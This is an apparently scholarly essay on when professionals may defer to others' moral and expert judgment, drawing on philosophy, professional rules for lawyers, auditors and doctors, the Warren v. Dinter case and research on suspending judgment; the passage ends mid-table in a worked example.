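Fileva herself explains this by suggesting that people in modern Western societies expect every competent adult to help work out what is right, much as they expect citizens to take part in politics. Nobody expects this in chemistry, where the best way to reach the truth is to leave it to chemists. In one of her examples, a journal asks two people to review a manuscript, and the first knows that the second is the better judge. It would still be wrong for the first to copy the second's verdict, even if this made the verdict more likely to be correct, because the journal wanted two opinions. Similarly,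 if a hospital requires two doctors to agree before a treatment goes ahead, a doctor who signs because the other one did removes the safeguard.

### The puzzle for moral realism

McGrath uses the oddity of moral deference to raise a problem for moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which do not depend on what anyone thinks about them. If some such facts are hard to discover, some people are presumably better at discovering them than others. Deferring to those people should seem as ordinary as asking a geographer about a river. Since it doesn't, perhaps people do not really believe in such facts.

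Non-cognitivists have a simple explanation for why moral deference seems odd. They hold that moral judgments express attitudes, such as disapproval, and do not describe facts. On this view, Maggie has no special access to the truth about whether eating meat is wrong, because there is no such truth. Melanie has adopted Maggie's disapproval, which is about as odd as adopting someone else's dislike of olives.

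*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) argues that this explanation works only for crude versions of non-cognitivism, which cannot make sense of moral disagreement. If Melanie's disapproval and a butcher's approval are only feelings, it is hard to see what the two disagree about. More sophisticated versions can explain disagreement, but they then tend to let people rely on each other's moral judgments. Allan Gibbard, for instance, thinks that another person's finding a norm credible can count in favour of accepting it. So non-cognitivists with more plausible theories also have to explain why moral deference seems odd.

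Matheson's example of God casts doubt on the inference that if deferring on a question seems odd, there is no fact of the matter. It seems odd to believe in God on an expert's word, but few people would conclude from this that there is no fact about whether God exists. Fileva adds that a community that expects everyone to help search for moral truth is evidently committed to the view that moral truth exists.

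### The case for deferring

In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch defends deference by appealing to a duty to minimise the risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. If a doctor knows that a colleague gets fewer hard moral decisions wrong than she does, but insists on deciding for herself, she exposes her patients to greater risk for the satisfaction of working it out. Enoch concludes that deferring is sometimes a duty and can even be admirable. Knutzen, a moderate pessimist about moral deference, agrees in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* that refusing to defer can be reckless.

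Harman (2015) would reject a principle that this argument seems to need. On Harman's view, people ought to do what morality actually requires, whether or not they are sure what that is. If so, a doctor who does wrong by following a reliable colleague has still done what she ought not to do. The colleague's judgment remains useful, since a doctor who wants to do what morality requires has to find out what that is. But following the best judge available might not be enough to show that she acted as she should.

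Sliwa starts with ordinary moral advice. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents for more money, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. This is a normal thing to do, and they have two good reasons for it. Their own interests may bias them, since they will have to pay whatever the parents don't, and the friend may be better at recognising unfairness. Sliwa compares this skill to reading X-rays, which people learn by seeing many of them. A doctor might likewise ask a colleague about an X-ray because the colleague is better at reading them, or because her own judgment may be biased, for example when the patient is a friend and she badly wants the result to be normal.

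Hills would reply that taking advice is different from deferring, because the couple use what the friend says to guide their own thinking. Sliwa answers that this would sometimes defeat the purpose of asking. If the couple asked the friend because they were biased, the same bias could affect their decision when they thought it over.

According to Sliwa, the standard examples look bad for reasons other than the deference. In one of them, a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child. It is disturbing that he had to ask, but given that he didn't know, phoning was the best thing he could do. In another, someone defers to a friend about vegetarianism. The problem there is that thoughtful people disagree about it, so another friend might have given the opposite answer. An art collector would have the same problem if experts disagreed about whether his Monet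 was genuine. In other cases, people ask for advice so that they can blame the adviser later, which is objectionable whatever the question is.

Fileva finds it unclear when Sliwa would approve of moral deference, because if the answer to a moral question is obvious, there is something wrong with the person who asks, and if it is controversial, the adviser isn't reliable. I think the answer is that many moral questions are difficult without being controversial. The wedding is one of them, and so are many of the questions professionals ask each other. Fileva's own position is moderate. She thinks moral deference needs a reason, whereas a diner can let a friend work out the tip merely because it's convenient.

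*A Plea for Moral Deference* (Sreenivasan 2015) goes further than most optimists and denies that deferring needs any excuse. Sreenivasan imagines not knowing whether generosity requires him to pay for a poor cousin's hotel, and asking a friend who is a good judge of generosity. If he cannot understand why her answer is right, he will lack that understanding whether he defers, guesses or does nothing, so the lack is no reason to avoid deferring. If he could work out the answer himself, he may have been wrong not to try, but the same criticism would apply if he had guessed.

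This seems right about a single decision. It is less comforting for a professional who faces the same kind of decision every week, because she may be able to learn by next year what she cannot understand today.

### A conflict of interest

Suppose a law firm partner asks a junior lawyer to act for the buyer of a company she advised two years ago. She worries that she cannot be loyal to both the buyer and the company. The partner says there is no problem, and she believes him.

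Part of her question is what the rules count as a conflict, and deferring on that is as unobjectionable as deferring on a legal defence. Another part is whether she would in fact hold back for the sake of her old client, which she can judge better than the partner can. The rest is a moral question about how much loyalty a lawyer owes to former clients. She might well defer to an experienced lawyer about that, but Sliwa's first reason for seeking advice, to escape the influence of one's own interests, counts against choosing the partner, who earns money if she takes the case. A lawyer outside the firm would be a better choice even if he knew slightly less.

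Professional rules may permit her to follow a supervisor in some circumstances, but that doesn't settle whether she has reason to believe him. Knutzen adds that someone who isn't in a hurry can suspend belief and think further, so she can leave the question open on Monday if the partner doesn't need an answer until Friday. Knutzen also argues that it is generally worse to keep a moral belief on someone else's word than to acquire it that way. It would be a failing if she still believed in twenty years' time that such cases were acceptable only because a partner had once said so, whereas she could believe for just as long, on a zoologist's word, that arctic foxes change colour without any such failing.

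The lawyer's deference is also a problem because recognising divided loyalties is part of her job. Howell remarks that a surgeon who brings a textbook into the operating theatre is not much of a surgeon, even if he follows it perfectly, because he is supposed to know what it contains. Howell doesn't think this explains what is wrong with Gary, who never applied to be a moral agent, but it does fit the lawyer, who applied for her job.

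### The hospital ethics consultant

Some hospitals employ ethics consultants to help staff with moral problems. Suppose a ventilator is keeping an unconscious man alive, and he has almost no chance of recovering. One of his daughters says he would have wanted the doctors to stop, and the other disagrees. The doctor in charge asks the consultant, who recommends switching off the ventilator.

If anyone is a professional moral expert, it is presumably the hospital bioethicist. Reisner and Van Weelden define a moral expert as someone whose moral beliefs are each much more likely to be true than a non-expert's, and they leave open whether hospital bioethicists meet that definition. A degree in bioethics shows that somebody has studied the arguments, but not that they are right more often.

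The consultant probably knows more than the doctor about the law, the hospital's policies and how similar disputes have ended. Deferring to her on these is no harder to justify than deferring to the haematologist about bleeding. Experience may also help with the moral question. Sreenivasan argues that even if everyone had the same capacity for moral knowledge, some people would have learned more than others. A consultant who has sat with many divided families has had many chances to learn. She may be good at telling when a relative means "he would have hated this" and when they mean "I can't bear to watch this".

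But while a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right that a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour, nothing that happens after the machine is switched off will show whether the consultant was right to recommend it. She therefore gets much less correction from experience than a radiologist does, and the doctor has much less evidence for judging her. The doctor can use Howell's method of testing her on cases where the answer is clear, but these are not the cases that reach a consultant.

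Sreenivasan also points out that being a good judge of one virtue doesn't make someone a good judge of what is right overall. A consultant may be excellent at working out what a patient would have wanted but have no special skill at weighing this against the needs of another patient waiting for the bed. If the consultant on duty next week would have recommended the opposite, Sliwa's point about controversy applies, and the man's treatment would depend on who was on duty.

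The hospital may still have good reasons to give the recommendation some standing. The daughters disagree, and somebody has to propose what to do. An outsider who has listened to both is a better choice than an exhausted doctor who has argued with one of them. This is deference to a role, so a doctor can accept the recommendation as a fair way to settle the dispute and still voice her doubts about it.

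### When the client asks why

The doctor can also expect the daughters to ask for reasons. If she answers "The ethics consultant judged so," they will learn where the decision came from but not why it was right. Fileva notes that people generally don't accept this kind of answer to moral questions. Someone who says "the war is just because Beth told me so" has not given the sort of reason others can examine.

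On factual matters, a colleague's judgment is often a good reason to give a client. If the patient awaiting a hip replacement asks why two days off her anticoagulant is long enough, her family doctor can say that a specialist in clotting drugs advised it, which should increase her confidence. But if she asks why she should risk a stroke to avoid a bleed, "the haematologist thinks bleeds are worse" is no answer, because she may not think so herself.

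Brown's discussion of which facts a patient must know to make an autonomous decision helps to settle how much explanation the doctor owes her. A man considering a vasectomy has to know that it will make him infertile, but he doesn't need to know how the body produces sperm. By the same standard, the hip patient needs to know that pausing the drug makes a bleed less likely and a stroke more likely, and roughly how likely each is, but she doesn't need to know how the drug works. So the family doctor may defer about a good deal and still give her patient the reasons she is owed, provided she gets those reasons from the haematologist before she hangs up.

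Sliwa recommends asking an adviser "What makes you think so?" as an easy way to find out whether he has thought about the problem and understood the question. A professional who asks this also gets something to tell her client. If the adviser's reasons convince her, she may no longer be deferring to him.

In an emergency, a doctor who has no time to ask for a colleague's reasons may act on the colleague's word alone. She can still find out the reasons afterwards, and the patient may well want to hear them.

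### The patient's own values

A haematologist who has never met this patient could not know from his training how much she dreads a stroke, even if his moral judgment were perfect. Brown points out that because relatives know the patient, they can often help patients see what a medical decision would mean for the things they care about in ways that clinicians cannot. Her sister may therefore be a better adviser on this question than any specialist.

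The threshold formula of Djulbegovic and colleagues can be rearranged to separate what the specialist can supply from what he cannot. If p is the patient's risk of a clot, a drug that prevents clots is worth taking when

V < (p × R) / H

V is her own view of how bad the harm is compared with a clot. The terms on the right, her risk and how often the drug prevents clots and does harm, are all matters of fact. For the drug in the earlier example, the right side comes to (0.01 × 0.8) / 0.02, or 0.4. A specialist could therefore say, "She should take it if a bleed seems less than 0.4 times as bad to her as a clot, and otherwise she shouldn't." This gives the family doctor all his expertise without deciding anything on the patient's behalf. The family doctor then only needs to find out whether V is above or below 0.4.

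Specialists seldom talk like this, and for many patients the answer would be the same for any sensible value of V. When it would differ, the doctors should ask the patient what she wants, even if they could guess well. Her sister might predict her choice correctly nine times in ten, but autonomy, as Brown describes it, involves acting on one's own values without being controlled by others, and a correct prediction does not give the sister or the doctors permission to choose for her. If the patient asks, "What would you do?", the family doctor may tell her, but should make clear that the answer depends on how much the doctor herself minds a stroke. She should not pass on the haematologist's view of how bad a stroke would be as though it were a medical finding.

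## What professional rules and courts require before one may rely on a colleague

Professional bodies and courts have rules about when one professional may rely on another. A junior lawyer who takes a partner's word that she has no conflict of interest might have a defence if her former client complains, even if it turns out that she had one. These rules are worth comparing with philosophers' accounts of deference because tribunals need definite conditions to decide real cases.

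### An arguable question

American states mostly base their rules for lawyers on the American Bar Association's Model Rules. Rule 5.2 covers subordinate lawyers, who work under another lawyer's supervision. The North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 5.2 Responsibilities of a Subordinate Lawyer* uses the model wording. The first part of the rule holds lawyers to the rules of conduct even when they act on someone else's instructions. The second part makes an exception for a subordinate who follows "a supervisory lawyer's reasonable resolution of an arguable question of professional duty."

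The official comment, which appears in Maryland's *Md. R. Att'y 19-305.2*, explains the exception. If a question has only one reasonable answer, both lawyers have a clear duty and are equally responsible for fulfilling it. If the question is arguable, someone has to decide, ordinarily the supervisor. The comment's example is whether two clients' interests conflict, which is almost exactly the junior lawyer's problem. If the partner's answer was reasonable, it should protect the junior lawyer from discipline even if it is later challenged successfully.

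The exception lets her defer to the partner because of his role, whether or not he knows more than she does or is disinterested. She could think he was probably wrong and still be protected, as long as a reasonable lawyer could have given the same answer.

A junior lawyer must still judge whether the question is arguable and whether her supervisor's answer is reasonable. The Orange County Bar Association's *My Boss Made Me Do It Won't Cut It* (2019) advises junior lawyers in California to work out for themselves whether what their boss wants would break the rules. Holt, discussing how states have modified the rule, notes that New York has added a comment about evaluating the supervisor's conclusion. The patient told to take 4,000 pills faced a similar difficulty, but it is less serious for the lawyer, because seeing that a question has two defensible answers takes less skill than knowing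 which is better.

A supervisor's order can also matter outside the exception, because some violations require knowledge. A junior lawyer who files a frivolous pleading (a court document with no serious legal basis) on a partner's instructions may not have known it was frivolous.

Critics doubt that the exception is worth having. *The Silliest Rule of Professional Conduct* argues that it applies so rarely that even inventing a suitable case is hard, and that where it might apply, it is hard to see why someone who followed unethical instructions should escape discipline. The second complaint is weaker than it sounds, because an instruction within the range of reasonable answers is not obviously unethical. But this strengthens the first complaint, because if the partner's answer was reasonable, a tribunal might not discipline the partner either, and the lawyer who followed it hardly needs a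 special defence. Carol Rice, whom the Orange County Bar Association cites, complained in 1997 that a defence of superior orders sends young lawyers the wrong message.

### Checking the colleague

Auditors have a much more demanding rule, which starts with the adviser's competence. Someone auditing a mining company may hire a geologist to help decide whether the company has valued its ore correctly. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies, covers this in its standard *AS 1210*. Under that standard, the auditor should find out about the geologist's qualifications, reputation and experience of this type of work, and should not use the geologist's work if these show too little knowledge or skill.

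The auditor should also look for ties between the geologist and the mining company, such as a job, an investment or a relative on the staff. If there is a tie, the auditor can hire someone else, or can keep the geologist and do more to test the data, assumptions and methods behind the valuation. The auditor should tell the geologist about anything that could affect the work, and should compare the geologist's findings with the other evidence.

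How closely an auditor should review the geologist's findings depends on how much the auditor's conclusion rests on them, how great the risk of a serious misstatement is, and how capable the geologist is. The PCAOB tells auditors what to look at and how what they find should change the amount of checking they do, though it doesn't set a numerical level of confidence. Neither the preemption view nor the total evidence view included such guidance on how a person should arrive at her confidence that an adviser is the better judge.

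The PCAOB adopted this version after its oversight work had shown that firms differed in how they used specialists. According to the PCAOB's *Auditor's Use of the Work of Specialists*, specialists had also become more important as companies made more use of fair values and other estimates. The standard covers only fields outside accounting and auditing. The PCAOB regards income tax and information technology as specialised areas of the auditor's own field, so the ordinary rules on supervising an audit team apply to them instead. An auditor therefore can't treat a tax specialist as an outsider whose field the auditor needn't understand. Howell made a similar point about the surgeon who needs a textbook in the operating theatre.

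Doctors' rules require less checking. The American Medical Association's *Consultation, Referral & Second Opinions* tells doctors to consult only people who have appropriate knowledge and skills and the necessary licence, to share the patient's information as far as confidentiality allows, and to explain the reasons for any recommendation clearly to the patient. A family doctor who told her patient only that "the haematologist said so" would not meet the last requirement. This is ethical guidance, and the AMA explains in its *Opinions on Patient-Physician Relationships* that it does not intend such opinions as rules of law.

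The AMA's opinion contains no instruction for the family doctor to test the specialist's conclusion against other evidence. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Consultations, Referrals, and Transfers of Care* comes closer to giving one. Under it, the doctor who asked for the consultation treats the patient using the consultant's opinion, professional judgement and other considerations, including the patient's preferences and other illnesses. This resembles the total evidence view and leaves little room for preemption.

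In Britain, the General Medical Council regulates doctors. Its *Delegation and referral*, in force since January 2024, covers doctors who ask a colleague to provide care on their behalf and doctors who arrange for someone else to take over part or all of a patient's care. A doctor who delegates must be confident that the colleague has the knowledge, skills and training for the task, or will be adequately supervised. The colleague's grade and professional registration provide some reassurance. Whether delegating or referring, the doctor must pass on the relevant history and explain what the patient needs. A phone call for advice is neither delegation nor referral, so the guidance applies only loosely to the family doctor's call.

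### Trust without checking

German law starts from the *Vertrauensgrundsatz*, or principle of trust, under which a doctor must meet the standards of their own specialty and may assume that a colleague from another specialty is doing the same. HDI (2023), a German insurer, reasons that specialists could not work together smoothly if each had to check and question everything the other did.

The professional associations of German anaesthetists and orthopaedic surgeons adopted the principle in an agreement about operations, the BDA's *Vereinbarung über die Zusammenarbeit bei der operativen Patientenversorgung* (2002). Each doctor carries out the tasks of their own specialty independently and takes responsibility for them, so during a hip replacement the surgeon does not have to check whether the anaesthetist has chosen the right drug. Deutsch, a legal scholar, calls this a horizontal division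 of labour, in which independent doctors in the same or neighbouring fields can rely on what the others report and do. A vertical division of labour is one between a senior doctor and a junior.

Doctors may not ignore warning signs when they rely on a colleague. They must still consider whether what the colleague tells them is plausible, and anyone who notices an obvious mistake must make sure it is corrected, whichever specialty it belongs to. Doctors may also rely on each other only for dangers that fall entirely within one doctor's field. If a surgeon uses a hot instrument near where an anaesthetist is giving oxygen, the heat and oxygen together create the danger of fire, so neither doctor can leave it to the other. The plan to pause apixaban may be a similar case, because a pause that suits the surgeon could still be too long for a patient with a high risk of clots.

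A German specialist may therefore rely on a colleague unless something looks wrong, whereas an American auditor may rely on a geologist only after making enquiries. This difference makes some sense. A hospital has already checked that its anaesthetist is qualified, and a surgeon can't stop mid-operation to check again. The auditor chooses the geologist and has weeks to look into the choice, and the company whose accounts are under review may have an interest in the geologist's answer.

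### *Warren v. Dinter*

A phone call similar to the family doctor's led to the Minnesota Supreme Court case *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). In August 2014, Susan Warren, 54, went to a clinic in Hibbing with abdominal pain, fever and chills. She saw Sherry Simon, a nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who can diagnose and treat patients). Tests showed an unusually high white blood cell count. Simon thought Warren had an infection and needed to be hospitalized, and prepared a letter to tell Warren's employer.

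Simon could not admit the patient herself because the local hospital belonged to a different health system. She phoned the hospital, which randomly assigned her call to Richard Dinter, one of three hospitalists on duty. Hospitalists are doctors who work only in the hospital, and these three decided which patients it would admit.

They spoke for about ten minutes and later disagreed about what they said. Simon testified that she described the symptoms and abnormal results to Dinter and asked him to admit Warren, and that he said it wasn't necessary. Dinter remembered hearing only some of the results. On his account, she only asked whether Warren should be admitted, and he replied, "to what end?" They agreed that he blamed the results on diabetes and advised her to get it under control and see Warren again on Monday.

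Simon had never heard that uncontrolled diabetes could raise the white cell count. She testified that she asked Dinter whether it could, and that he said yes. She still thought Warren should be hospitalized, so she went to Jan Baldwin, a doctor at her own clinic, hoping Baldwin could help arrange it. Baldwin agreed that diabetes could explain the count. Simon prescribed drugs for diabetes and pain and sent Warren home. Three days later, Warren's son found her dead. She had died of sepsis caused by an untreated staph infection.

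The son sued Dinter and the hospital. Two lower courts dismissed the claim because Dinter had never been Warren's doctor. The Supreme Court reversed them five to two, according to the Insurance Journal's *Minnesota Supreme Court Malpractice Ruling Has Doctors Concerned* (2019). The majority held that a doctor acting in a professional capacity owes a duty of care to someone who is not their patient if the doctor can reasonably foresee that this person will rely on the doctor's work and be harmed if it is done badly.

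The majority found this principle in the court's earlier cases. In a 1919 case, a doctor wrongly told parents that their daughter's scarlet fever was no longer contagious, and they caught it. In a 2004 case, three doctors left a mother unaware that nobody had tested her disabled daughter for fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition, and she had another child with it. The court had also applied the principle to a lawyer who told a woman she had no case, though he claimed she had never become his client. Many other states require a doctor–patient relationship, and the majority acknowledged that Minnesota's rule was less common.

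The court did not decide whether Dinter had been negligent. The lower courts had ended the case without a trial, so the judges had to assume that Simon's account was true and ask whether Dinter could have owed Warren a duty. The two sides' medical experts disagreed about whether he had met the standard expected of a hospitalist and whether admission to the hospital would have saved her. The majority left both questions for a trial.

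The majority also insisted that the case was not about informal advice. Simon had already reached her own diagnosis and rang only because the hospital's procedure required it, and Dinter used the hospital's power to refuse her patient admission. Minnesota courts have not settled whether a doctor who gives a colleague informal "curbside" advice owes a duty to the patient. A Kansas court has held that a doctor who gives an informal opinion to a treating doctor owes the patient no duty. Under that rule, a patient harmed by the haematologist's careless advice about apixaban could probably sue only the family doctor.

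Justice Anderson, dissenting with Chief Justice Gildea, thought Dinter could not have foreseen that Simon would stop trying to get Warren admitted to hospital. Simon had her own duty to Warren and other ways to fulfil it. Baldwin testified that sending a patient to the emergency department was always possible, and that she had once done so herself when a hospitalist disagreed with her. Dinter had never spoken to Warren or seen her records. Simon had told him that the physical examination was essentially normal, and had probably not mentioned that Warren's abdomen was bloated. Simon also did not rely on Dinter alone, testifying, "I had two physicians that changed my mind."

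The majority replied that if this were right, hospitalists would have a standard but no legal obligation to meet it, because they could always assume that somebody else would get around their decision. They added that one doctor's carelessness does not excuse another's. This seems the better argument about Dinter. Anderson's points suggest that Simon may have been wrong to rely on Dinter, but that would not entitle him to be careless. No court decided whether she was wrong, and the son's suit against her employer was settled.

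Simon's grounds for deferring were still weaker than they may have seemed on the day. Dinter was presumably competent, but he was judging a confusing case from a short description. His explanation was new to her, and although Baldwin confirmed that diabetes could raise the count, this did not rule out an infection. Simon also seems to have confused two kinds of deference. The hospital had given Dinter authority over its beds, so she could not simply overrule him on admission. She was still free to keep her own diagnosis, over which the hospital had given him no authority, yet she never considered prescribing an antibiotic.

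Anderson warned that the decision would discourage professionals from helping each other. He thought it would deter the best advice most, because people are most likely to rely on it. Miller (2020), in *Torts*, a law review note, likewise feared that such a broad duty could end curbside consultations. Researchers could test this prediction in Arizona, Iowa, Oregon and South Carolina, where courts have also allowed some claims without a doctor–patient relationship. But a specialist who knows that no patient can sue has one less reason to ask about the kidneys before answering.

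### The conditions compared

The rules for the five professional groups differ in what they require before one person relies on another.

| | US junior lawyers | US doctors | British doctors | German specialists | US auditors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Competence** | No condition | Appropriate knowledge, skills and licence | Confidence in the colleague's knowledge, skills and training | Assumed | Auditor must assess it |
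| **Information** | No condition | Share it, within confidentiality | Pass on what is relevant | Doctors must coordinate | Tell the specialist what could affect the work |
| **Independence** | No condition | Recommendations must follow the patient's medical needs | No condition | No condition | Auditor must assess it and check more if it is weak |
| **Warning signs** | The supervisor's answer is unreasonable | None listed | The colleague is suspended or struck off | An implausible report or an obvious mistake | Conflicting evidence, disclaimers, unsuitable methods |
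| **Arguable question** | Required | No condition | No condition | No condition | No condition |

The lawyers' column is nearly the reverse of the auditors', probably because a junior lawyer defers to a supervisor when somebody has to decide, while an auditor defers to a geologist because the geologist knows more. For the lawyers, it matters that the question is open, since nobody needs to settle a clear one. The supervisor's competence matters less, because the junior is also a lawyer and can recognise an unreasonable answer. When an adviser knows things the other person doesn't, it would be odd to require that the question be arguable. A family doctor has as much reason to ask a haematologist about something all haematologists agree on as about something they dispute.

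Independence is a formal condition of reliance only for auditors, who check what a company has an interest in presenting well. But a surgeon who earns a fee for operating also has an interest when advising whether a patient needs surgery. The AMA tells the doctor making the recommendation to base it on the patient's medical needs. That helps only if the surgeon complies, whereas the PCAOB's standard gives the person relying on the advice a condition to check.

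The rules also divide responsibility in different ways. Under the GMC's guidance, a doctor who delegates properly remains accountable for the decision to delegate, for the instructions and, if in charge of the patient, for the overall care, but not for what the colleague then does or fails to do. In Germany, specialists are in principle liable only for their own field.

A junior doctor can gain similar protection by asking for help. According to a headnote to OLG Nürnberg's *Endurteil v. 15.01.2024* (2024), a judgment of the regional appeal court in Nuremberg, a first-year trainee is not liable for treatment errors if he discusses the treatment with the head physician and follows the recommendations. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since ruled in the same case, so the Nuremberg judgment is not the final decision.

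The family doctor who phones a colleague for advice is relieved of less responsibility than any of these people. She has neither handed over care nor followed a superior, so the patient will reasonably hold her responsible if the advice turns out badly. Under *Warren*, holding the colleague responsible as well would not reduce her own duty.

### Whether the adviser must be able to stop

None of these rules requires an adviser to be able to suspend judgment before a colleague may rely on them, though Sarma considers this necessary. Several do require professionals to know their limits and get help. Under the GMC's guidance, a doctor who accepts a task from a colleague must be capable of carrying it out, with supervision if necessary. If the doctor becomes concerned at any point about doing it safely, they must seek help or ask someone more experienced to take over, even if they have already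 agreed to do it alone. The GMC's *Supporting continuity of care and safe delegation* sets a stricter rule for medical students. They must not carry out a task if it is unfamiliar or they don't believe they can do it safely, and they must tell a supervisor or another healthcare professional.

People can follow these rules only if they can notice when a task is beyond their competence, so the rules presuppose something like Sarma's meta-level mechanism. But the rules concern whether a person is competent to do a task, and suspension of judgment also concerns whether anyone has enough evidence to answer a question. The haematologist may be as competent as any colleague he could call about a patient whose kidneys work too poorly for the PAUSE schedule to apply, but passing the question on won't help if nobody knows the answer. He needs to be able to say that the evidence doesn't settle it, which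 no duty to refer requires.

Under the PCAOB's standard, if a specialist's report contains disclaimers or limitations that affect how the auditor can use it, the auditor ordinarily has to do more work or ask the specialist to do it. The auditor must also do more if the specialist lacked a reasonable basis for the data or for an important assumption, whether or not the specialist admitted it. An auditor who checks well enough could still use the work of a geologist who never doubts anything, but the checking would take longer and might miss things that an honest disclaimer would have revealed.

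Negligence law might require an adviser to withhold judgment in some cases. Minnesota's courts expect doctors to have the skill and learning of colleagues in good standing, and to use them with due care. A careful hospitalist who had ten minutes on the phone and no records might have told Simon that he couldn't judge without more information. If so, giving her a firm answer would have been a breach. But Anderson complained that the majority never specified which standard Dinter was supposed to have broken, and the ruling left that for a trial. Even if a jury found that Dinter should have withheld judgment, that would show only that he had a duty to do so in that case, not that nobody may rely on an adviser who can't withhold judgment.

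The absence of Sarma's condition from these rules means little. Drafters seldom write down a condition they expect everyone to meet, and these drafters had human colleagues in mind, so they could assume that a geologist or an anaesthetist is able to say "I don't know."

Professional rules and court decisions cover the deferring professional's ability to stop in more detail than the adviser's. The junior lawyer must notice when a question has only one reasonable answer, the German surgeon when the anaesthetist makes an obvious mistake, and the auditor when the geologist's figures don't fit the rest of the evidence. Sarma's requirement that "each" professional be able to stop therefore has clearer support in the rules for the person who defers than for the adviser.

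## How professionals notice that they do not know

Professional rules assume that doctors can tell which tasks are beyond them, and an adviser on the phone needs the same ability. The haematologist can say "I don't know" only if he notices that he doesn't, and the family doctor who called him would struggle to notice it for him. Philosophers have asked when someone in his position should withhold an opinion, and psychologists have tested whether people do so in the right cases.

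### What it is to suspend judgment

In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) hold that people are justified in taking the attitude to a claim that fits their evidence. People should believe the claim if the evidence favours it, disbelieve it if the evidence counts against it, and suspend judgment if it favours neither side. On this view, suspending judgment is a fallback, as it was for the haematologist asked about a patient whose kidneys work too poorly for the PAUSE schedule to apply.

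Taken strictly, this account implies that evidence only slightly in favour of a belief can justify it, and its authors accept this. If a handful of old case reports made it 55% likely that two days was enough, the haematologist could justifiably believe that it was. He would still be reckless to tell the family doctor so without a warning. A rule about what to believe therefore can't also serve as a rule about what to advise, because an adviser has to consider what happens if the advice is wrong.

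Evidence that hasn't arrived yet causes another difficulty. *Suspension in inquiry* describes someone choosing a phone plan the day before a consumer magazine publishes a guide to them. The coming guide seems a good reason not to decide today, but standard accounts of justified belief can't count it as one, since it isn't yet evidence for or against any plan. The haematologist would be in the same position if a blood test were due back that afternoon. A defender of evidentialism could reply that the haematologist may believe whatever his present evidence supports, as long as he waits for the result before advising anyone.

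In *Suspended judgment*, Jane Friedman argues that suspending judgment is, or at least involves, an attitude of its own. Elsewhere she describes it as the "I don't know" or "I can't say" option. In her later papers, as Flamini (2024) summarises them, someone who suspends judgment about a question is inquiring into it and aims to answer it. A haematologist who suspended judgment in this sense would keep the question open after the call and perhaps look for more studies. This describes many good advisers, but it seems too strong as a definition. The haematologist might conclude that such patients are too rare for anyone ever to run a trial, and stop looking, but would still have suspended judgment.

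Flamini argues that one thing people call suspension of judgment is a mental act that someone can perform while still believing an answer. The haematologist might be convinced that two days is enough but refuse to treat the matter as settled until he has checked. This refusal matters more to the family doctor than his private conviction, because she hears only what he is prepared to say.

A haematologist may be unsure what to advise for different reasons. If the patient has failing kidneys, she is unlike the patients he has evidence about. If the patient needs a tooth extracted, he may have plenty of evidence that doesn't clearly favour either course. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) similarly distinguishes between outliers and ambiguous cases for computer programs that can decline to classify something. An adviser could be good at spotting one kind of difficulty and bad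 at spotting the other.

### From a feeling of confidence to an answer

Psychologists usually divide the process into monitoring and control, following Nelson and Narens (1990). *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) applies this framework to doctors. Monitoring means judging how well one knows something, as the haematologist does when he considers whether the relevant facts come to mind and whether he has treated similar patients. Control means choosing what to do based on that judgment, such as answering, looking something up or suggesting a colleague. Together these make up metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, which is the closest thing in psychology to the meta-level mechanism in Sarma's claim.

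In the 1990s, the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith described how monitoring leads to control. An answer comes to mind with a feeling of how likely it is to be right. The person gives the answer if that feeling reaches their criterion, which is the lowest level of confidence at which they are willing to answer, and otherwise withholds it. The criterion rises as errors become more serious, so people withhold more, according to the summary of their work in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

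Fraundorf and colleagues describe the procedure that Koriat and Goldsmith used to test whether people can tell which answers to withhold. Participants first answered general-knowledge questions. A wrong answer lost them money, but they could skip any question for free. They then went through the questions again and had to answer every one. They were much less likely to be right on the questions they had skipped, so they had detected what they didn't know.

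People can also give a vaguer answer instead of none. Fraundorf and colleagues imagine a doctor who has to estimate how long an infection will take to clear and can say five weeks, four to six weeks, or two to eight. In experiments, people gave wider ranges when they were less sure. The haematologist is more likely to be right if he says "two to four days" than if he says "two", but the family doctor still has to give her patient a date.

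### Where to set the criterion

The best criterion depends on what a right and a wrong answer are worth. Suppose that a right answer gains G, a wrong answer loses L, and withholding neither gains nor loses anything. If the answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth on average

pG − (1 − p)L

An adviser should answer when this is more than zero, which means when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, so he should answer when

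p > L / (G + L)

The confidence threshold for answering is one half if a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, and 0.9 if it loses nine times as much.

In three experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline any question. Some participants had money at stake, and some could see advice from an AI system. The results for those without advice show whether stakes alone make people more cautious. In this group, participants with 10 cents to win or lose on each answer declined 21% of questions in the first experiment, 41% in the second and 39% in the third, compared with 17%, 32% and 35% for participants with no money at stake. Only the difference in the second experiment was statistically significant.

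So the stakes may have raised people's criterion for answering, but not enough. Since the possible gain and loss were equal, participants should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. In the first two experiments, those with money at stake still gave more wrong answers than right ones, so on average they would have earned more by declining every question.

### A hundred phone calls

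A hypothetical example shows how much the haematologist can gain by deferring. Suppose he makes a hundred decisions about pausing anticoagulants. He is right in 95% of the eighty that involve familiar kinds of patient, but in only 55% of the twenty that involve unfamiliar kinds. Each error does 10 units of harm. Passing a decision to a better-informed colleague does 1 unit, because it causes delay and takes up the colleague's time.

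The formula measures gains and losses against withholding, which here means passing the call on. Passing a call on loses him 1 unit and a correct answer loses him nothing, so G is 1. A wrong answer loses him 10 units instead of 1, so L is 9. The threshold is therefore 9 / (1 + 9), or 0.9, and he should answer the familiar calls and pass the unfamiliar ones on.

If he answers everything, he can expect four errors on the familiar calls and nine on the unfamiliar ones, at a cost of 130. Other policies compare as follows:

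| Calls he passes on | Cost of errors | Cost of passing on | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 130 | 0 | 130 |
| 20 at random | 104 | 20 | 124 |
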